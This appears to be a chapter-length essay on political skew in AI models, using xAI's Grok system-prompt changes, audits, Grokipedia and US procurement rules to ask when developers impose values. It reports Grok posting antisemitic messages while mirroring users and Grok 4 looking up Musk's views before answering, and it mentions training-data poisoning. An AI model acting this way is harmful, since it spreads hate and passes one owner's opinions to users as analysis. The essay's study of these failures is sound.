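A quicker method was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained that this can alter a model's behaviour without a full update. Between July 4 and July 7, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

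On July 8, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic messages. It linked Jewish surnames with "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with anti-white hate, it named Hitler. xAI took the account offline that afternoon and later apologized for its "horrific behavior".

In a statement that *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, xAI blamed the posts on old instructions, not the new ones. It said that a software update on the night of July 7 had accidentally added the old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. Its engineers experimented with the instructions and identified three that had caused the posts. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way,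 like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to repeat and reinforce hateful opinions that users had already expressed. Musk similarly said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

If xAI is right, Grok's tendency to follow users contributed to its antisemitic posts at least as much as its politics did, since users only had to write in that tone to get them. This is awkward for defenders of instruction-following, although they could reply that it was xAI, rather than users, that instructed Grok to match a user's tone.

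There are reasons to doubt the explanation. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people doesn't appear in xAI's published prompt history. He also quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt change alone. A model trained differently might have received the same instructions and never praised Hitler. After the apology, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims but required empirical evidence for them rather than anecdotes.

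### Replaying Grok's old instructions

The New York Times tested how the changes had affected Grok's opinions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used at different dates.

With the prompt from May 16, Grok would not answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 version, it associated the left with more violent incidents. This doesn't strictly contradict the claim that angered Musk, which was about deaths rather than the number of incidents. With the July 8 version, it described the number of genders as potentially infinite, and three days later it answered that there were only two.

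By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on the government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third of the answers, most of them on social issues, had moved further left. Probably nobody at xAI wanted that leftward shift. Perhaps instructions to be bold and independent bring out whatever leaning a model already has on a subject, but the test cannot show this.

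The count is weaker evidence of a general move to the right than it sounds. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The division between economic and social questions is more striking than the total, and the changes on individual questions were large. The method also depends on whether xAI published every instruction Grok received, but xAI's own account of July 8 suggests it had not.

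A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the slant in the public version came largely from the prompt, and xAI was supplying versions with different political leanings to different customers at the same time. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, warned against overestimating xAI's control over Grok, noting in eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* that it still criticizes Musk every day.

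### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Users soon noticed that it searched X for Musk's posts before answering some contentious questions. When Willison asked it to choose between Israel and Palestine in one word, its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the conflict. It did the same for abortion and American immigration policy, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), but not for a question about the best type of mango. It was also less likely to consult Musk when the question was "Who should one support?" rather than "Who do you support?" The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok did not mention Musk in most cases.

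Grok 4's published instructions did not tell it to look for Musk's opinions. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked for what xAI or Musk might think. If this is correct, nobody at xAI chose the behaviour, even though it gave users the opinions of Musk, the company's owner.

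xAI first added a note to the prompt that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. On July 15, it told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This rules out one source of opinions without supplying another. A model that can't look up Musk's view on immigration has to rely on its training or on whatever else it finds, so the instruction may simply restore the kind of default that Musk had complained about.

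Reports differ on whether Grok kept its permission to be politically incorrect. According to The Decoder's account of the Times investigation, xAI restored it on July 15, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI removed it. Both could be right, because xAI uses separate prompts for its chat app and for the account that replies to people on X.

### From the prompt to an encyclopedia

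Musk has since made Grok's politics a selling point. In early 2026, he called Grok 4.20 "BASED" and said it was the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude ultimately answered yes, and Gemini described the issue as complex. xAI has also become more open about testing. It released Grok 4 without a model card, but the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on "epistemic bias".

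Audits from 2026 don't make clear whether Grok now leans left or right. Grok gave mostly left-leaning or balanced answers in the Washington Post's test in June, but in October it recommended the Republican in 92% of midterm races when researchers forced it to choose, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

The most lasting change may be Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which xAI launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, or "Wokepedia" as Musk calls it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several language models with different leanings to compare the two encyclopedias' articles on members of governments. It found a bias in favour of most politicians, particularly those on the economic right, and less favourable treatment of those with socially liberal views.

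*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example of this happening without a false statement. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia's version opens by calling DeWine a longstanding "pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political writing put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. Such extreme probabilities for single sentences probably reflect the program as much as the author, but the sentences do differ in emphasis.

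A system prompt affects only the product that uses it, but other developers may train their models on an encyclopedia like Grokipedia. A slant that xAI deliberately put into Grokipedia could then appear in models whose developers never chose it, as phrases from Chinese state media have. Some of xAI's own users will also get other companies' defaults. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reports that xAI's agent app now uses whichever model suits the task, including Anthropic's.

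### Correcting a model by prompt

xAI changed Grok's instructions several times within two weeks in July 2025, which would have been very difficult with training alone. The low cost also means that one person can make a correction without much thought. In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change when users noticed and attributed it to someone who had not yet absorbed its culture. In May, somebody made an unauthorized change to the prompt, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and to require a review of changes.

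This makes a correction by prompt easier to inspect than one made through training, as long as the company publishes the prompt. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published its prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading systems. But a published prompt may be incomplete. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the October 2026 election test found additional instructions in some of Grok's requests that they couldn't see beforehand.

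Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without seeing the prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, collect answers to the same questions at two different times and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the lists from each time, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and calculate the cosine similarity

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|),

which is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction. They then shuffle the answers to each question between the two sets many times and recalculate s. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, they conclude that something has changed.

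In a test that used Grok 4's real system prompt, this method detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 cases without one. It was right 95% to 100% of the time with simpler prompts that secretly gave GPT and Claude models a religion or a belief in a conspiracy theory. But it can't show whether the answers that differ moved left or right, and a harmless change of style could set it off. With a 5% threshold, checking 20 topics every week would produce about one false alarm a week on average.

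Prompts work quickly but apply broadly, so an instruction to distrust the media affects answers about vaccines as well as answers about Musk. Broad corrections may have changed Grok's answers about climate science in this way. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes Grok as repeating familiar denialist arguments that earlier versions had not made. Grok attributed the change to xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral, but a chatbot's account of its own development is poor evidence. Training is not reliably more precise, since Google's tuning led to inaccurate historical pictures and made the model refuse harmless requests.

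### Choosing what to correct towards

A developer that wants to remove a skew has to decide what should replace it. For pictures of nurses, Google could aim for equal numbers of men and women, the proportions in the profession worldwide, or those in the user's country. Raghavan promised "a range", which could mean any of these.

Meta's rule that a model should not refuse one side more than the other is easier to defend, because a liberal and a conservative could both accept it even if they agreed on nothing else. But the rule doesn't settle what the model should answer when asked whether immigration should be reduced. Meta's aim of not favouring some views over others covers that question, but it raises the old problem of deciding where the middle lies.

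xAI's stated target was truth, but Musk's complaints often served as the practical one. They identified particular answers as wrong, sometimes on matters of value and sometimes on matters of fact. This makes mistakes more likely, because a claim that annoys the owner may still be supported by the evidence, as the one about deadly violence was.

### Whether correction creates an imposition or admits one

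Some critics think corrections make matters worse. The Present Age's *Meta's Right Turn* argues that Meta embraced a bias while claiming to fix one. On this view, an unchosen skew is an accident, but a company imposes one when it picks a different leaning and trains or instructs the model to adopt it. Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilization is the best example. It changed overnight, for everyone who asked, from an opinion that nobody is known to have chosen to one that Grok's owner holds.

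The opposite view is that users were already living with values they had not chosen. Someone who asked an early image generator for a chief executive and got a white man every time had not asked for a white man. A developer who corrects such a default accepts responsibility for it and states an aim that critics can dispute. Despite the embarrassing pictures, Google's case supports this view, because the company admitted the fault, withdrew the feature and worked on it for six months.

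The two views are compatible, since a company can take responsibility for one value by imposing another. How much it imposes depends partly on what it trains the model to do. A model can learn to refuse both sides at the same rate without agreeing with either, but changing its answer to "low fertility rates" requires it to take a side. The degree of imposition also depends on whether users can still get something else. Google's correction was at its worst when it overrode what people had asked for, and it would have imposed much less if it had varied only the details they left unspecified.

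xAI gave Grok some freedom to override users too. After the antisemitic posts, its prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question demanded a partisan answer or a particular format. That could stop people from extracting one-word verdicts and presenting them as Grok's opinion. It could also frustrate someone who simply wants the strongest case for one side.

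## Whether imposing a value requires intending it

Musk promised that Grok would give a new answer about the greatest threat to civilization, but nobody is known to have asked for most of the leanings that researchers have measured. Whether a developer can impose a leaning it never asked for depends partly on what counts as imposing. Philosophers have long argued about related questions, such as when a technology embodies a value, when an obstacle takes away someone's freedom and when one person interferes with another. Few of them were writing about chatbots, so their answers need some adapting.

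### Values that designers put there

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, tie a technology's values to its designers' intentions. They say an object embodies a value if people designed it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of the design. A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers build it to hold back floods and it does. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because using it doesn't promote well-being. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

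By this standard, a model does not embody an unchosen skew, even if the skew appears in its answers every day. A similar problem arises with recommender systems, which pick what people see next. Designers may build one to serve customers and find that it keeps showing them one-sided material. Defenders of the account deny that the system embodies this fault, but they think designers who see it recur acquire a duty to redesign the system. So a developer might have a duty to correct a skew that it did not build into its model.

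Critics object that this makes a technology's values hard to discover. Two assistants could give identical answers about immigration, one because its maker wanted them and the other by accident, and users would need the makers' internal emails to tell which one embodied a value. On a rival approach, an object's values depend on what it makes people more likely to do, regardless of what its maker intended. The usual objection is that an object would then embody any value that someone could promote by misusing it, as with the bread knife. That objection has little force in the case of skews, because someone who asks an assistant a question is using it as its maker intended.

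### Who shut the door

Miller (1983), in *Constraints on freedom*, considers a person who can't get out of a room. Whether the person is unfree, or merely unable to leave, depends on how the door came to be shut:

| What happened | Miller's verdict |
|---|---|
| Someone shut the door to trap the person | Unfree |
| Someone shut it without checking whether anybody was inside | Unfree |
| The wind shut it, and the man whose job was to check the rooms at seven was out on a private errand | Unfree |
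| The wind shut it, and at half past six a busy passer-by, who knew about the seven o'clock check, ignored a call for help | Not made unfree by the passer-by |
| The man checked the room, missed the person, who was hiding in a cupboard, and shut the door | Not unfree |
| The wind shut it, with nobody nearby and nobody assigned to check | Not unfree |

Miller holds that an obstacle limits freedom when someone is morally responsible for it, meaning that others can fairly ask that person to justify it. The person may have a good justification. Someone can be responsible for an obstacle without intending it, through carelessness or neglect of a duty.

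Others think only deliberate obstacles count. *On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Patrick Day, in which an employer locks up for the night without realizing that his secretary is still at work. She forgives him the next morning. She would have been furious if he had locked her in on purpose, and Day concludes that he would have violated her liberty only in that case. Miller replies that incompetent lawmakers who fail to foresee a law's effects can make people angrier than sincere but misguided ones. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines someone who locks a room to trap one person, not knowing that a second person is also inside, and it would be odd if only one of the two were unfree.

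Isaiah Berlin gave a better reason to care about intention, which is that deliberate restrictions are insulting as well as inconvenient. He quoted Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does". But Hindriks (2016) argues in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator* that restrictions resulting from indifference are disrespectful too. That seems right, and it applies to some of the groups whose opinions models matched badly in 2023, such as widowed people and Mormons. A company that tests its assistant only for bias between Democrats and Republicans bears those groups no ill will, but they could reasonably feel that nobody thought about them.

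The economist Friedrich Hayek used the intention view to defend free markets. In his view, if millions of people's choices leave someone poor, nobody has taken away that person's freedom, because nobody intended the result. A developer could make the same defence of a skew that comes from the web, since no single writer decided the balance of opinion there. The defence works well for the writers but less well for the developer, because the developer is a single company.

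All these arguments assume an obstacle. A slanted answer doesn't lock anybody in, and a user who wants the other side can usually ask for it. The comparison to an obstacle is closer for users who ask for an answer from their own group's outlook and get a caricature.

### Interference and the power to interfere

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists the ways one agent can interfere with another's choice: removing an option, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Pettit notes that some philosophers reject this view because they think an agent can interfere without knowing it. In the 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit held that interference has to be more or less intentional and can't happen by accident.

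A slanted answer about immigration doesn't remove any options or threaten anyone. It could count as interference only if it misrepresents something, which for Pettit includes manipulating how a person understands an option. A developer that doesn't know its assistant gives slanted answers can hardly be manipulating anyone.

But Pettit's main concern is domination, which doesn't require interference. Suppose an employer could fire workers for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit thinks the employer still dominates them, because they speak only with permission. The employer must know about this power, but the workers don't have to.

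On this view, a developer's ability to change everyone's answers tomorrow matters more than whether it chose today's skew. A company that can rewrite its assistant's opinions overnight has some power over its users even if the current answers are balanced. This power is much weaker than an employer's, because users can switch to another assistant and journalists may report a sudden change. Pettit also reserves the most serious complaint for power over choices that are important for flourishing, and accepts that social norms can sometimes protect people well enough.

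### Defaults that somebody has to set

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. A school cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the line, and children take more of whatever is there. Thaler and Sunstein think the manager should choose an arrangement that makes the children better off, as long as they can easily take something else. Similarly, an assistant that writes a paragraph about immigration has to begin with some argument, so its developer might as well choose the order carefully.

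In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply that deliberately shaping someone's choices is different from the background influences everyone lives with. Habit or the layout of a street can affect a person's choices without putting them under anyone's control, but a person whom somebody else steers by exploiting flaws in how people decide loses some control to that other person. A developer that skews an assistant on purpose would therefore be doing something different from a developer that skews one by accident, even if both assistants gave the same answers.

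Thaler and Sunstein's argument that some default is unavoidable is most convincing once the developer knows about the skew and can choose whether to keep it. But that doesn't make every default equally acceptable, and their condition that people can easily choose a different one is hard to meet for groups that models portray badly.

A developer trains the model and puts it in front of users, who would never have read its answers if the developer had done nothing. Developers would therefore be making a poor comparison if they also said that they merely allow a skew, as a bystander allows someone to drown, and do not cause it. Miller thought that nobody could draw the line between acts and omissions clearly enough for it to decide such cases.

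The distinction between intending an effect and foreseeing it helps developers more. A dentist foresees that an extraction will hurt but doesn't aim to cause pain. One rough test is whether the plan would have failed without the effect. If a useful assistant lost its slight lean on immigration, the developer's plan would normally still succeed, so the developer only foresaw the lean. If Grok had kept its old answer about threats to civilization, Musk's plan would have failed, so by this test he intended the change. Foreseeing an effect without intending it is still not a complete excuse, because people who accept the distinction usually require a good enough reason for causing the side effect, and a developer would need one just as a dentist does.

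### Four ways to end up with the same skew

Suppose an assistant argues against reducing immigration in 60% of its answers and for reducing it in 40%. Its developer might not have noticed this lean, or might have measured it and left it in place. The developer might instead have found a different lean and trained the model towards the 60–40 split, perhaps because it matches a poll. Or campaigners might have planted text in the training data to produce the lean, without the developer's knowledge.

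The table shows whether the developer has done what each account describes. The entries for Day, Miller and Pettit are based on the assumption that the skew restricts or distorts somebody's choice.

| Account | Unnoticed | Measured and left | Trained towards a target | Planted by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed the model for the value (Kroes and van de Poel) | No | No, unless it adopts the lean as an aim | Yes | No |
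| Restrained someone intentionally (Day) | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Is morally responsible for an obstacle (Miller) | If it should have checked | Yes | Yes | If it should have caught the text |
| Interfered knowingly (Pettit) | No | Possibly | Yes | No |

The accounts agree that a developer that trains its model towards a particular split, whether 60–40 or 50–50, has chosen that split. They also clear a developer that looked hard for a skew and missed it.

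The accounts disagree about carelessness. On Miller's account, a developer that never tested its assistant's political answers is like the person who shut the door without looking inside the room. A developer that tested thousands of questions in English but missed a political bias that appears only in Swedish is more like the man who checked the room but not the cupboard. What counts as a reasonable check changes as testing gets cheaper.

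The philosopher Angela Smith offers a reason to hold people responsible for things they didn't notice. A lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep on duty has not chosen to ignore a struggling swimmer, but Smith argues that such omissions can at least sometimes reflect a person's judgment about what matters. A company that checks every release for speed and coding ability, but never for political slant, has arguably shown what it considers important, though the same omission by a small team that ran out of time may not show this.

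The accounts disagree most about a skew that the developer has measured and left in place. Kroes and van de Poel's definition doesn't cover it, though the duty to redesign might. Under Miller's account, the developer owes people a justification, and it may have a good one, such as that every correction it tried made the assistant less accurate about wages. Under Pettit's, a developer that advertises the assistant as neutral despite having test results that show otherwise comes close to deceiving its users, while one that publishes the results is much harder to accuse of manipulation.

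When campaigners plant text in training data to skew a model, they intend the skew, but the developer does not. Defenders of the design account accept that people other than the original designers can redesign a technology, so they might have to count the campaigners among the model's designers. They would not have to count the officials who scripted the Chinese state media articles found in training text, if those officials were thinking only of newspaper readers. Once the developer discovers planted text and leaves its effect in place, it is in the same position as with any other skew it has measured and left.

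### Imposed, responsible, or obliged to change it

Each of three judgments about a skew can be true without the others: that the developer imposed the value, that it is responsible for the value, and that it ought to change the value. People who argue about skews often treat these judgments as one.

A developer can impose a value that it has no duty to change. For example, users have to live with OpenAI's rule that its models call slavery wrong, but few people would want the company to drop it.

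A developer can be responsible for a skew without having imposed it, at least if imposing requires intention. The clearest example is a company that never ran a test. A developer can also be responsible for a skew that it has no duty to remove because the available remedies are worse than the skew, but it still owes people an explanation.

A developer can also have a duty to change something it was not responsible for. If campaigners planted text so skilfully that no reasonable filter would have caught it, the developer did nothing wrong by training on it. But only the developer can repair the model, so it should probably act once it learns of the problem.

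Critics confuse responsibility with imposition when they show that a company should fix a skew and conclude that it forced its politics on people. Defenders also confuse the two when they show that nobody intended the skew and conclude that the company is not responsible for it. Much of what critics want, such as testing, publication and a public justification, follows from responsibility alone. The charge of imposition adds a complaint about being subject to somebody else's will. Better testing would not resolve that complaint, because a company can measure a value accurately and still have chosen it for everyone.

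### The American ban on intentional bias

The US government has written an intention test into its rules for buying AI. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

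Another sentence in the neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological views in a model's answers, unless the user asked for those views or can easily find out about them. Read literally, this sentence covers only one of the four versions of the immigration skew, the one in which the developer trained the model towards a target, and only if that target counts as partisan or ideological. Even then, the developer could probably keep the target by making it easy for users to find. The sentence also permits an accidental lean, even one that users can't see.

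There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A hidden, deliberate lean is the easiest kind to condemn on every account discussed here, and a ban on all leans would require a definition of neutrality, which the order doesn't contain. However, the order's demand that models be neutral doesn't mention intention, so an agency that relied on that part alone might reject a model for a lean that nobody chose.

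The order's first example shows how hard it is to apply a test of intention. It describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and attributes this to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The description closely matches Google's Gemini. Google chose to show a range of people, but says it did not intend the inaccurate historical pictures. Whether Google "intentionally encoded" the fault depends on whether it had to intend the particular result or only the general aim.

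The order required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11, directs vendors to measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. This goes beyond an intention test, because measurement detects a lean whether or not anybody intended it. A pure intention test would also give vendors a reason not to look for a lean, since they could then say they didn't know about it, and requiring measurement removes that reason.

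The guidance is otherwise fairly mild. GovExec (2025) reports that agencies should avoid forcing vendors to reveal model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) and should ask for enough documentation to assess how the vendor manages risks. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though OMB advises them to check such models before use. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

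Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. On May 8, the Department of Energy issued *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which explains to its contracting officers how to carry out the memo and remains in effect until the department rescinds it. The executive order requires new contracts to include the two principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

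That penalty gives vendors a reason to take the principles seriously, but it may seldom apply to unchosen values. In *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the guidance doesn't bar agencies from buying any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. A vendor that finds a lean it never intended could therefore report it and, in many cases, keep selling the model unchanged.
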